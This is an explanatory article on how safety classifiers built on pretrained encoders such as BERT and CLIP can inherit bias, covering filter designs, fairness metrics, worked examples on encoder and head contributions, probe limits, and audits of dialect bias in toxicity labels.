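# How safety classifiers built on pretrained encoders inherit the biases of those encoders

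## How a safety classifier is built on a pretrained encoder

A safety classifier is a model that scores how harmful content is, so that a platform can block harmful content, remove it or send it to a human reviewer. Social networks run these classifiers on posts, chatbot operators run them on prompts and answers, and people who assemble training data for image generators run them on photographs gathered from the web. Most builders start with an encoder, a large model already trained on general text or images that turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding. They then add a small classifier, called the head, that turns the embedding into a harm score.

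These filters make more mistakes on content linked to some groups of people than to others. Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*, found that image filters flag harmless pictures of women more often than harmless pictures of men. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, found that rewriting a harmless prompt in certain dialects of English makes one text filter more likely to flag it. The encoder is a plausible cause, because it learned from an enormous quantity of human writing and photographs, including stereotypes, but it is not the only possible one. How much it contributes to the bias depends on how the parts of a filter fit together.

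### From input to decision

Given the invented post "That new track is filthy, I'm dead," the filter first splits it into tokens (words and fragments of words). The encoder then passes the tokens through a stack of layers that adjust each token's representation based on the tokens around it. An encoder of the usual size of BERT, the text model Google released in 2018, turns the post into an embedding of 768 numbers. Texts that people use in similar ways tend to get similar embeddings, though no single number stands for rudeness or music.

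The head multiplies these numbers by weights that it learned from labelled examples and adds them up. With two classes it produces two totals, say 1.2 for "safe" and 0.4 for "unsafe". A standard formula, the softmax, converts the totals into a probability:

score = e^0.4 / (e^0.4 + e^1.2) ≈ 0.31

The last part is the threshold. If the operator has set it at 0.5, the post goes through. If "filthy" and "dead" had raised the "unsafe" total to 1.4, the score would have been 0.55, and the filter would have flagged the post even though it is a compliment.

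A safety classifier processes a photograph the same way. Suppose the photograph shows a swimmer on a beach and the encoder is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on pairs of images and captions so that a picture and its caption receive similar embeddings. The filter shrinks the photograph to 224 by 224 pixels, CLIP turns it into 768 numbers, and the head turns those into a single score, say 0.62. In their audit, Leu and colleagues counted an image as NSFW ("not safe for work", the usual label for sexual or otherwise explicit content) when a filter of this kind scored it above 0.7, so the photograph would pass. The same score would get it removed at the default threshold of 0.5 given in *NSFW Filter*, a page in NVIDIA's 2026 documentation for a tool that cleans image datasets.

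### Four designs

The text filter in which Kim and colleagues found the dialect effect is a fine-tuned version of DistilBERT, which is itself a compressed version of BERT. Its builder, michellejieli, reports in *Fine-tuned DistilRoBERTa-base for NSFW Classification* training it on 14,317 Reddit posts to separate two classes, NSFW and safe for work. Fine-tuning adjusts the encoder's own weights along with those of the head, so the encoder's embedding of a given post changes. Training on the labels can therefore overwrite or strengthen an association from pretraining, though some fourteen thousand posts from one website are a limited sample for either purpose.

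In the second design, the encoder is frozen, meaning that its weights do not change, and the builder trains only the head. LAION, an organisation that compiles open collections of images and captions, distributes a widely used filter of this type. Leu and colleagues describe it as a frozen CLIP encoder followed by a three-layer network, which LAION trained on about 242,000 images from its own LAION-5B collection. LAION did not specify how it chose those images, so outsiders cannot easily check whom they show. Because the encoder is frozen, the labels can change only how the head weighs the encoder's 768 numbers. If CLIP gives two photographs nearly the same embedding, the head will normally give them nearly the same score.

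It is also possible to train nothing. The safety checker that accompanies Stable Diffusion v1.5, an open image generator, compares the CLIP embedding of each generated picture with a stored list of text embeddings that stand for forbidden concepts. The comparison uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

If the similarity to any stored concept exceeds a set threshold, the checker returns a black image. Leu and colleagues count 17 concepts, while *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) counts 20 and gives "nude" and "sex" as examples. Nobody labelled images or trained a head for this filter, so unequal errors can only come from CLIP or from the choice of concepts and thresholds. The filter is therefore the closest thing in practice to a test of the encoder alone.

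The fourth design, the guard model, starts from a generative language model, the kind used in chatbots. In *Llama Guard*, Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023) collected 13,997 prompts and responses, had Meta's in-house red team (staff who probe the company's models for weaknesses) label them, and fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on three quarters of the set. The model takes a written list of forbidden categories and a conversation, and generates the word "safe" or "unsafe". The probability of that first word is the score. An operator can rewrite the list of categories without retraining the model, which is not possible with a fixed head.

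Like a classifier built on an encoder, a guard model converts text into vectors before it produces a word, and it carries over whatever pretraining left in its weights. The two designs also overlap. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model from Alibaba in two versions. One generates its verdict as text. The other, like an encoder-based classifier, adds classification heads to a pretrained model, one for the user's prompt and one that scores each token of the answer as it appears. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) discusses an arrangement that takes even less compute, in which a small classifier reuses the internal features of a frozen language model, so no second language model has to process the text.

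### Why builders reuse encoders

The first reason to use a pretrained encoder is that it reduces the number of labels a builder needs, which matters because harmful material is unpleasant to look at and slow to annotate. Qu and colleagues compared several filters, including a CLIP classifier with five heads, for sexual, violent, shocking, hateful and political images. Its builders trained it on 800 labelled pictures. NudeNet, which doesn't use a pretrained model, needed roughly 160,000 automatically labelled images to recognise explicit content alone. But the CLIP classifier's 800 pictures can cover little of how harmful and harmless images vary across ages, skin tones and countries, so its heads otherwise depend on distinctions that CLIP already makes.

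*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026), which proposes a filter for image generators, keeps CLIP frozen and adds a small network because retraining the encoder would take a lot of computation and memory and would be hard to fit into existing systems. A trained head is also more accurate than just comparing images with stored concepts. According to NVIDIA's *NSFW Content Filter*, an older documentation page, a light layer on frozen CLIP detects explicit images significantly better than CLIP alone.

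Encoders are still used to classify text, alongside much larger guard models. Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues (2026), in *GLiGuard*, fine-tuned an encoder of 0.3 billion parameters and compared it with guard models of 7 to 27 billion. On harmful prompts, it reached an average F1 of 87.7, against 89.4 for the best guard model. (F1 combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that are flagged.) It also processed up to 16 times as many inputs in the same time. That trade will appeal to an operator who must check every message, but an average F1 over whole benchmarks doesn't show whose messages are misclassified.

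CLIP heads are also still in use. Under NVIDIA's 2026 instructions, the user computes a CLIP embedding for every image in a dataset and then runs the filter, which downloads LAION's head (about 20 megabytes) and by default removes every image that scores above 0.5. According to NVIDIA's *NSFW Classifier*, another page for the same tool, the purpose is to keep a generative model from learning to produce unsafe material. Errors at this stage are easy to miss because there is no user to complain about a missing post. When the filter removes a harmless photograph of a person, the next model trains on one fewer picture of that kind of person.

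Reusing one encoder also exposes many classifiers to the same biases. Four of the five conventional image classifiers that Qu and colleagues tested take their features from CLIP. If CLIP associates some group with sexual content, all four could pick up that association, regardless of who built their classification heads.

### Measuring unequal errors

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of harmful items it lets through. A classifier can treat a group worse by silencing its members through false positives, leaving them unprotected through false negatives, or both. An audit should ideally report both rates, but often it cannot. Leu and colleagues, for example, measured only false positives, on images they took to be safe, because they had no properly annotated collection of explicit images.

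A disparity is a gap in an error rate between two groups, and auditors express it in two ways. Kim and colleagues subtract the false positive rate for standard American English from the rate for a dialect, which gives a difference in percentage points. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, divide the false positive rate for comments that mention an identity term such as "gay" by the rate for comments in general. The choice between subtracting and dividing can reverse a conclusion. Suppose that groups A and B each write 1,000 harmless posts, and that an operator tries the same classifier at two thresholds.

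| Threshold | Group A, wrongly flagged | Group B, wrongly flagged | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 (20%) | 260 (26%) | 6 points | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 10 (1%) | 40 (4%) | 3 points | 4.0 |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the difference between the two groups' false positive rates but triples the ratio. Group B's harmless posts go from being 1.3 times as likely as group A's to be flagged to being four times as likely, so an operator could truthfully say the disparity had shrunk and a critic could truthfully say it had grown. The ratio of the groups' pass rates for harmless posts makes the higher threshold look fairer, since group B's pass rate is about 93% of group A's at 0.5 and 97% at 0.9. Differences are better for measuring how many people a filter harms, and ratios for measuring how unevenly it spreads the harm, though ratios are inflated when the underlying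 rates are small. From here on, disparities are differences in percentage points unless otherwise stated.

The table also doesn't show that a threshold of 0.9 will let more harmful posts through. Researchers compare classifiers without choosing a threshold by using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. A classifier that guesses gets 0.5, and one that ranks every harmful item above every harmless item gets 1.

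A classifier can have equal AUCs within two groups and still treat them quite unequally. Suppose that group A's harmless posts score 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40 and its harmful posts 0.55 and 0.75, and that every post from group B scores 0.20 higher than its counterpart. Every harmful post outscores every harmless post in its own group, so both groups have an AUC of 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the classifier flags none of A's harmless posts and one in three of B's. An AUC computed across the groups does detect the shift, since A's harmful posts outscore B's harmless posts in only five of six pairs, an AUC of 0.83.

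### Where the inequality can enter

Four parts of the process can produce such a gap. During pretraining, the encoder may have learned to associate a group's language or appearance with harmful content. The labels may be skewed because annotators judge one group's harmless posts more severely. For example, the DistilBERT filter targets text that is "inappropriate and unprofessional", a standard that leaves much to the annotator's judgment of register. The training examples may include too little harmless material from a group, or may show the group mainly in harmful contexts. Finally, as the table shows, the threshold determines how large a gap in decisions results from a gap in scores.

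Steed and colleagues named the suspicion about the encoder the bias transfer hypothesis, which holds that stereotypes and other associations from pretraining carry over into the finished classifier and do harm there. In the strong form, the encoder mostly determines the disparity, so a builder who wants a fairer filter should begin by choosing or repairing the encoder. In the weak form, the encoder contributes something, alongside the labels, the mix and the threshold. (The terms are not settled. Steed and colleagues describe "mostly determined" as a weaker version of the hypothesis, although when they test the strong hypothesis they take it to predict that bias in the encoder should count for more than bias in the fine-tuning data.) The weak form is hard to refute, since almost any effect of the encoder would satisfy it. The strong form is easier to refute, and it is the one that would change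 what builders do.

Researchers cannot tell which of these causes produced a disparity by auditing only the finished classifier. Group B's 40 wrongly flagged posts could result from an encoder that places B's dialect near abuse, annotators who mistook B's jokes for insults, or a training set in which the dialect appeared mostly in hostile posts. The error rates would look the same in each case. Measuring the encoder as well is of limited help. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) point out that research on bias transfer, including their own, mainly establishes correlation. We should expect a correlation even if the encoder contributed nothing to the disparity, because the pretraining text and the labelled examples come from the same society and share its stereotypes. To separate the causes, a researcher has to change one part of the classifier, hold the others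 fixed and see whether the disparity changes.

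## What theory says a classifier can inherit from its encoder

On paper, it is easy to change the encoder while holding the head fixed, or the reverse. Take an invented encoder that turns each post into two numbers, z₁ and z₂, instead of 768. The first tracks how harmful the post is, and the second tracks whether the author wrote it in a dialect. The head flags a post if the weighted sum of the two exceeds the threshold, which is 2 here:

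w · z = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ > 2

(Leaving out the softmax doesn't change the classifier's decisions, because with two classes a softmax score exceeds its threshold exactly when a weighted sum like this one exceeds some matching value.) Harmless posts in standard English scatter around the point (0, 0). The scatter is the same for every group and follows a normal distribution in which the two coordinates are independent and each has a variance of 1.

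### Two sources of the same disparity

In case A, the encoder places harmless dialect posts around (0, 2), where they are easy to tell apart from standard posts but no closer to harmful posts. A head with weights (1, 0) ignores the dialect coordinate and flags 2.3% of harmless posts in both groups. Now suppose annotators marked too many harmless dialect posts as harmful, and the head learned weights (1, 0.4) from their labels. The average harmless dialect post then scores 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 instead of 0, and the head flags 13.3% of harmless dialect posts, compared with 3.2% of harmless standard posts.

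In case B, the encoder also moves harmless dialect posts along the harm coordinate, to (0.8, 2). The head (1, 0), which treated the groups equally in case A, now flags 11.5% of harmless dialect posts and 2.3% of harmless standard ones. A head with weights (1, −0.4) cancels the shift, since 0.8 − 0.4 × 2 = 0, and flags 3.2% of harmless posts in both groups.

| Encoder's position for harmless dialect posts | Head | Standard posts flagged | Dialect posts flagged |
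|---|---|---|---|
| A: (0, 2) | (1, 0) | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| A: (0, 2) | (1, 0.4) | 3.2% | 13.3% |
| B: (0.8, 2) | (1, 0) | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| B: (0.8, 2) | (1, −0.4) | 3.2% | 3.2% |

If δ is the displacement between the two groups' harmless posts, the gap between their average scores is w · δ. The encoder determines δ and the head determines w, so the disparity depends on both. The gap is 0.8 both for the skewed head in case A, where the labels cause it, and for the head (1, 0) in case B, where the encoder causes it. An encoder can therefore distinguish a group's posts without causing any disparity. It does cause one if it places the group's harmless posts near harmful ones and the head doesn't compensate. A head will normally learn to compensate only if its training data includes enough correctly labelled harmless posts in the dialect.

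*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues, 2026) proved a more general version for linear heads with any number of classes and groups. The gap in average scores between any two groups is at most a constant times the square root of HSIC, a measure of the statistical dependence between group membership and the features that the head uses. The constant grows with the head's largest weight and with the number of features. If no dependence remains, no linear head can produce a gap in average scores. But a filter flags posts that score above a threshold, so groups with equal averages can still be flagged at different rates. If harmless dialect posts had the same average score as standard posts but a standard deviation of 1.5 instead of 1, the head (1, 0) would flag 9.1% of them.

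How the correction in case B affects missed harmful posts depends on where the encoder places those posts. Suppose harmful standard posts lie around (4, 0). If the encoder shifts harmful dialect posts as it shifts harmless ones, to (4.8, 2), the corrected head misses 3.2% of harmful posts in both groups. But if it places them at (4, 2), the corrected head misses 13.3% of harmful dialect posts, whereas the head (1, 0) missed 2.3%. In that second case, the builder would have equalised the false positive rates but left dialect speakers less protected from abuse in their own dialect.

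### Deleting the group coordinate

Deleting the dialect coordinate works in case A but not in case B. In case A, the head can no longer penalise dialect, however skewed its labels are. In case B, the deletion removes the means of correction and leaves only z₁, on which harmless dialect posts sit 0.8 too high. Raising the threshold to 2.8 would lower the false positive rates to 0.3% for standard posts and 2.3% for dialect posts, but the filter would still flag harmless dialect posts about nine times as often, and it would miss 11.5% of harmful standard posts. Deleting the whole direction (0.8, 2) along which the groups differ would work, because it leaves z₁ − 0.4z₂, the combination that the corrected head computes. Concept erasure methods try to find and remove such directions.

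*Impossibility results for fair representations* (Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues, 2021) proves that this reversal can happen with almost any feature. For any feature that meets some mild conditions, there is a population and two sets of other features such that deleting the feature makes the most accurate classifier fairer with one set and less fair with the other. This can happen even if the feature is uncorrelated with group membership. The effect also depends on the goal of whoever trains the head. An extra feature never hurts a builder who wants a fair head, or one who wants to discriminate, because either can give it a weight of 0. Deleting a feature therefore can't make the first builder's head fairer or the second's less fair. It can do either when the builder simply maximises accuracy, which is probably the usual case.

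Deleting a feature can hurt a group even when the remaining features fully determine the right answer. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows this with a small linear model. The right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃, and a fourth feature, s = x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃, is redundant. The model is trained on one example, in which x₁ and s are 1, x₂ and x₃ are 0, and the answer is 2. Many sets of weights fit this example, and training picks the set with the smallest sum of squares. Without s, that set has a weight of 2 on x₁ and 0 on x₂ and x₃. With s, it has a weight of 1 on x₁ and 1 on s, which amounts to 2x₁ + 2x₂ − 2x₃. The model with s therefore happens to weight x₂ correctly, but it gives x₃ a weight of −2 instead of 2. Deleting s raises the error for people whose data vary mostly in x₂ and lowers it for people whose data vary mostly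 in x₃.

The effect arises when there are fewer examples than features, so the data don't determine all the weights. A head trained on 800 pictures, like that of one CLIP classifier in *UnsafeBench*, is close to this situation if each embedding has 768 numbers. In an image-task experiment, Khani and Liang found that the effect shrank as they added training data.

They also trained a word-based classifier, with no pretrained encoder, on 500 labelled Wikipedia comments that mention identity terms, and then replaced the terms with a placeholder. Accuracy on harmless comments containing "gay" rose by 19 points, but accuracy on toxic ones fell by 40. Across 17 identity terms, the largest gap in the detection of toxic comments fell from 70.1 points to 28.4. The replacement made the classifier treat the terms more equally, but partly because it missed much more of the abuse that mentions gay people.

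There is recent evidence that removing the wrong directions from a real encoder can also backfire. In *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models*, Mertia, Bhutra and colleagues (2026) trained linear heads on frozen CLIP embeddings of cars, using a dataset in which the background and a nearby object are both misleading clues to the type of car. Accuracy in the worst group fell from 38.7% without correction to between 3.2% and 11.3% after three methods removed directions for biases that a language model had proposed. When two of the methods were given the true biases, it was still only 17.7% and 21.0%. This is probably because the directions for background and object overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.58, so removing one leaves part of the other for the head to use. The study did not test people or harmful content, but nothing in the geometry is specific to cars.

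### The cost of removing all group information

Suppose that a builder does remove everything, so that the embeddings of two groups have the same distribution. Any head must then flag the same share of each group's posts, a condition called demographic parity. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, proved that this forces errors whenever the groups differ in their base rates, meaning the share of their posts that really is harmful:

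error in A + error in B ≥ |base rate of A − base rate of B|

If a share p of a group's posts is harmful and the filter flags a share q, it misclassifies at least a share |p − q| of the posts, even if the flagged and harmful posts overlap as much as possible. Since q is the same for both groups, their error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, so at least one group has an error rate of half that difference or more.

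For example, suppose that 10% of group A's posts are harmful and 4% of group B's. If the filter flags 4% of each group's posts, it misses at least 60% of A's harmful posts. If it flags 10% of each, it wrongly flags at least 6.3% of B's harmless posts. Any rate in between produces both kinds of error. At 7%, the filter misses at least 30% of A's harmful posts and wrongly flags at least 3.1% of B's harmless ones.

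Zhao and Gordon also tested partial removal. They trained a network on 1994 US census data to predict who earned at least $50,000 a year, which was true of 31.0% of the men and 11.3% of the women. They trained a second network to infer gender from the first network's features, and penalised the first network when the second succeeded.

| Weight of the penalty | Gap in positive predictions | Sum of the two error rates | Gap between the error rates |
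|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.9 points | 27.5 points | 11.5 points |
| 5 | 3.2 | 29.5 | 10.6 |
| 50 | 2.8 | 36.0 | 11.2 |

Removing most of the gap in predictions raised the summed error by 2 points, and removing the last 0.4 points of the gap raised it by another 6.5. The gap between the groups' error rates hardly changed. When the gap in predictions is only partly removed, the summed error must be at least the difference in base rates minus the remaining gap. With the heaviest penalty, this lower bound is 16.9 points, less than half of the observed error, so a classifier's actual error can be well above the bound.

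The bound also concerns demographic parity, which the operator of a safety filter should perhaps not aim for. A perfect filter would flag 10% of A's posts and 4% of B's, which violates demographic parity, yet its false positive and false negative rates would be zero in both groups. The bound therefore need not limit a builder who wants equal error rates, provided that the embedding keeps the information that separates harmful from harmless posts. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) makes a similar point in favour of accuracy parity, which requires equal overall error rates and doesn't rule out a perfect classifier. But Zhao and Gordon also prove that making the groups' embeddings more alike does force their error rates closer together if the labels contain little noise and the same decision rule is close to the best for both groups.

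If the base rates are equal, the bound is zero and removing group information need not reduce accuracy. But the base rates come from labels. If annotators mark too many harmless dialect posts as harmful, they create a false difference in base rates, and some of the "errors" included in the bound are corrections of wrong labels. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) reaches the related conclusion that when training and test data follow the same distribution, removing group information that an unconstrained model would have used may unavoidably remove information about the right answer too. The case for removing group information is therefore stronger when the builder has reason to distrust the training data.

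### Why no encoder is fair for every task

Lechner and colleagues proved that no useful encoder can be guaranteed fair for every later task. A vendor therefore cannot repair a useful encoder once and certify it as fair for whatever heads other companies train on it.

The first argument keeps the encoder and head fixed and changes only the population. Any classifier that flags some posts and not others could be used on a website where group A writes only posts of the kind it flags and group B writes only posts of the kind it doesn't. The flag rates would then be 100% for group A and 0% for group B. Error rates can differ in the same way, unless the classifier is always right or always wrong, because one group could write the harmful posts that the classifier catches while the other writes those that it misses. Real populations are rarely so extreme, but the argument shows that auditing a classifier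 on one platform doesn't guarantee anything about its results on another.

The second argument keeps the population fixed and changes the task. Suppose that 10% of group A's posts and 4% of group B's are harassment, 5% of each group's posts are spam, and no post is both. Suppose also that the encoder allows a perfect harassment head and a perfect spam head. In each group, 95 of every 100 posts are not spam. Used as a spam filter, the harassment head would wrongly flag 10 of those 95 posts for group A and 4 for group B. So not every head on this encoder has equal error rates for spam. Lechner and colleagues prove more generally that for two different tasks in the same population, at least one of which has unequal base rates, no encoder can allow perfect accuracy on both while guaranteeing that every possible head has equal error rates on both.

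The theorem requires fairness from every possible head, even an unlikely choice such as a harassment head used to filter spam, because much of the work on fair encoders aims to protect against a malicious user, who might choose any head. It is much less relevant to a builder who trains a head for its intended purpose. In the example, each head is perfect at its own task, so it makes no errors there that could fall unequally on the two groups. The theorem rules out a guarantee of fairness for every head, but it does not show that ordinary filters will have disparities, or how large they would be. Lechner and colleagues leave open how much an encoder could guarantee across similar tasks.

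*Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) nevertheless offers a guarantee. Its training procedure has a high probability of producing an encoder on which every later model, for every task, keeps the gap in positive predictions between groups below a chosen limit. This need not contradict the impossibility result, because Lechner and colleagues accept that demographic parity is achievable when the encoder's designer knows the population it will be used on. *Fair Representation* (2021) offers approximate guarantees for several definitions of fairness at once, and finds that where those definitions conflict, a fairer encoder is also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. Neither approach helps much with BERT or CLIP, whose makers could not know which platforms, languages or definitions of harm later filters would have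 to handle.

### When a probe misses the bias

If no encoder can be fair for every task, a builder might still check whether a particular one contains information about a group. The usual tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the group from the embedding. In *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models*, Krug and Stober (2025) trained probes on three image models from 2014 and 2015 to distinguish 126 combinations of race, age and gender, with at most 128 photographs of each. They treated higher accuracy as a sign of more bias.

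The two-coordinate example shows why that inference can fail. On harmless posts, the best linear probe for dialect has nearly the same AUC in both cases, 0.92 in case A and 0.94 in case B. Yet with the head (1, 0), case A produces no disparity and case B produces a disparity of 9 points. The probe's AUC depends mainly on the displacement of 2 along the dialect coordinate, while the disparity comes from the displacement of 0.8 along the other coordinate.

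The opposite mistake is to conclude that an encoder holds no group information because a probe detects little. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, September 2026) presents a theory of when a probe misses group information that is present. Its four main variables are class separation (s), signal purity (α), the sample size (n) and the curvature (κ) of the surface on which the embeddings lie. Class separation is the distance between the centres of the two groups' embeddings, measured in units of the spread within each group. Signal purity is the fraction of texts in the audit that reveal the group.

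Purity turned out to matter most. If texts that don't reveal the group lie midway between the two centres, the highest AUC that any probe can reach is

AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The three terms correspond to the pairs of texts that an AUC compares. In a share α² of pairs both texts reveal the group, in a share 2α(1 − α) only one does, and in the rest neither does, so that the probe can only guess. Even if s is enormous, an audit in which 30% of texts reveal the group cannot get above 0.755.

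Hai and Li tested this on six language models (BERT from 2018, four sizes of GPT-2 from 2019, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 2024) for gender, race, religion and age. When every sentence contained an explicit marker such as "man" or "woman", all 24 probes had an AUC of 1.000. When 30% of 300 audit sentences did, the AUCs for the same models fell to between 0.67 and 0.73. Given a separation measured once for each model and group attribute, the formula predicted AUCs across nine levels of purity with a median error of 0.015. The fit was worst for BERT, with errors of up to 0.048.

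Sample size determines whether a weak signal stands out from chance. Suppose an auditor in case B has 100 posts, half from dialect speakers, and only one post in ten reveals its author's group. In theory, the best possible AUC is 0.55, but with 100 posts chance alone typically moves the AUC by about 0.06. A standard test at the 5% level would detect the difference only about one time in four. To detect it four times in five, the auditor would need about 700 posts, plus those used to train the probe. The head (1, 0) would flag harmless posts in recognisable dialect five times as often as harmless standard ones. Real audits need even more data, since trained probes in Hai and Li's simulations needed 2 to 2.5 times the purity that the theory requires of a perfect probe.

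Curvature limits a linear probe in a different way. If the embeddings lie on a sphere, two groups can be far apart along the surface but much closer in a straight line, and a linear probe depends on the straight-line distance. That distance can't exceed 2/√κ, the diameter of a sphere with curvature κ. On a sphere with a radius of 1, opposite points are 3.14 apart along the surface and 2 apart through the middle. There is less evidence that this matters in practice. Hai and Li confirmed the formula on artificial data, but even there their estimates of curvature were off by 20 to 30%, so they treat the formula only as a rough correction for language models.

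A more powerful probe doesn't solve the problem, because the limit from purity applies to every classifier, linear or not. On the six models, the two kinds of nonlinear probe usually did worse than the linear one because they needed more data.

Texts without an explicit marker can also carry group information. Hai and Li trained a probe on explicitly gendered sentences and applied it to sentences that mention only a profession. It separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.87. An auditor who estimates purity by counting words like "she" will therefore underestimate how much group information is available to the encoder, as will a builder who hopes to make a filter neutral by removing those words.

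Hai and Li recommend reporting a failed probe as "underpowered" rather than "unbiased" unless the audit was large enough to detect an effect of a stated size. Even a well-powered probe shows only whether the group is detectable, which Hai and Li say is not evidence of downstream harm. A safety classifier's gap in average scores between groups depends on w · δ, the displacement along the head's weights, and measuring it requires a trained head and harmless posts from both groups.

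## Audits of the labels and the pretraining text

A pretrained encoder can't have caused a disparity in a classifier that doesn't use one. Older audits are useful because the classifiers that researchers tested before about 2020 were often so simple that they took little or nothing from pretraining, and they still flagged some groups far more often than others.

### Dialect and toxicity labels

Much of this work concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many but not all African Americans and by some other people. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, examined two collections of tweets widely used to train hate speech classifiers. Davidson and others built the first in 2017 by searching Twitter for terms in a hate speech lexicon. Paid online workers labelled 24,783 of the tweets, calling 77% of them offensive and another 6%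 hate speech. Founta and others built the second in 2018. It has 99,996 tweets, of which workers called 27% abusive and 5% hateful.

Neither collection records anyone's dialect, so Sap and colleagues estimated it with a model that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor published in 2016. That model used 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data to learn which words are typical of places with many Black, white, Hispanic or Asian residents. It estimates from a tweet's words how likely the tweet is to be in AAE, "white-aligned" English or one of two other varieties.

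The estimated probability of AAE correlated with the label "offensive" in the Davidson collection (r = 0.42) and with "abusive" in the Founta collection (r = 0.35). It correlated much less with the more serious labels, "hate speech" in the Davidson collection (r = −0.06) and "hateful" in the Founta collection (r = 0.14). The workers seem to have found AAE rude much more often than hateful.

Sap and colleagues then trained a classifier on each collection, using a small recurrent network that started from GloVe word vectors pretrained on 840 billion tokens. GloVe gives each word a single vector regardless of context, so it is much cruder than BERT, but it could still carry associations of its own. The classifiers' errors on tweets held back from training were distributed very unevenly.

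| Training data | Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Wrongly classed as offensive | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Davidson | Wrongly classed as harmless | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Founta | Wrongly classed as abusive | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Founta | Wrongly classed as harmless | 4.2% | 30.5% |

Each rate is a percentage of the tweets that the workers had put in a different class. The 46.3% therefore includes some tweets they had labeled hate speech, which a filter should block anyway, and the 30.5% includes missed spam. Even so, both classifiers were harsher on AAE than on white-aligned English. The rates also assume that the workers' labels are correct. If a worker wrongly marked a harmless AAE tweet as offensive and the classifier did too, the tweet counts as correctly classified, so the actual false positive rate for AAE could be higher.

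### Disparities without pretraining

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, tested classifiers without any pretraining. They used logistic regression, which works like a simple head, on weighted counts of single words and of two- and three-word sequences instead of an embedding. They chose these inputs partly to keep the biases of pretrained embeddings out of the results. They trained one classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, then ran all five on tweets by users who, according to the Blodgett model, wrote mostly AAE or mostly white-aligned English. The table gives the harmful class that each classifier predicted most often.

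| Training data | Who labelled it | Class | AAE users' tweets | White-aligned users' tweets | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | The researchers | Sexism | 8.3% | 4.8% | 1.7 |
| Waseem | Feminist and anti-racism activists | Sexism | 2.3% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| Davidson | Online workers | Offensive | 17.3% | 6.5% | 2.7 |
| Golbeck | The researchers | Harassment | 3.2% | 2.3% | 1.4 |
| Founta | Online workers | Abusive | 17.8% | 8.0% | 2.2 |

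No encoder contributed to any of these gaps, some of which are large. A gap appeared even when activists did the labelling. But the figures are shares of all tweets, not false positive rates, because the test tweets had no toxicity labels. If the two groups of users differed in how often they wrote abusive tweets, that would account for part of the gap.

Besides the annotators, the way the tweets were collected may also be a cause. Davidson and colleagues point out that AAE is over-represented in the 2017 collection because some of the lexicon's terms common in AAE are also common on Twitter. A classifier trained on that collection learns AAE mostly from tweets found by searching for offensive words.

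A skewed mix of training examples can bias a classifier even if every label is correct. *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Early classifiers trained on these comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The word "gay" appeared in 3% of toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. Since about 9.6% of comments were toxic, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" must have been toxic (0.096 × 3 / 0.5), so a classifier could learn to treat the word as a sign of abuse.

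To test this explanation, Dixon and colleagues trained the same convolutional network on three datasets: the original comments, the comments plus 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles that contained the over-represented identity terms, and the comments plus 4,620 random passages. They tested all three versions on 77,000 artificial sentences that combined identity terms with toxic and harmless templates. The average AUC was 0.952 with the original data, 0.960 with the targeted passages and 0.946 with the random ones. On ordinary comments, it hardly changed. The improvement from 0.952 to 0.960 is small, but the networks differed only in their training examples, so the examples must have caused it.

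### What annotators bring to the labels

Experimental evidence also suggests that the labels themselves are a source of bias against AAE. Sap and colleagues showed 1,351 tweets to three separate groups of online workers, with five workers in each group judging each tweet. The first group saw only the tweet, the second also saw its estimated dialect, and the third saw the tweet with the author's likely race, inferred from the dialect. The table shows how often the workers answered "yes" for AAE tweets.

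| Question | Tweet only | With dialect | With likely race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could this offend anyone? | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Does it offend you? | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

All the differences from the first column are statistically significant except the effect of dialect on whether the workers themselves were offended. The tweets were the same in every column, so something other than their text changed the labels.

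However, the instructions also told the workers that certain words are usually less toxic when a minority speaker uses them, and the worked examples for the third group included profane tweets by Black authors marked as not toxic. Some workers may have just followed the instructions, or may have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility that Sap and colleagues raise. The experiment also didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so it doesn't show how much relabelling would improve one.

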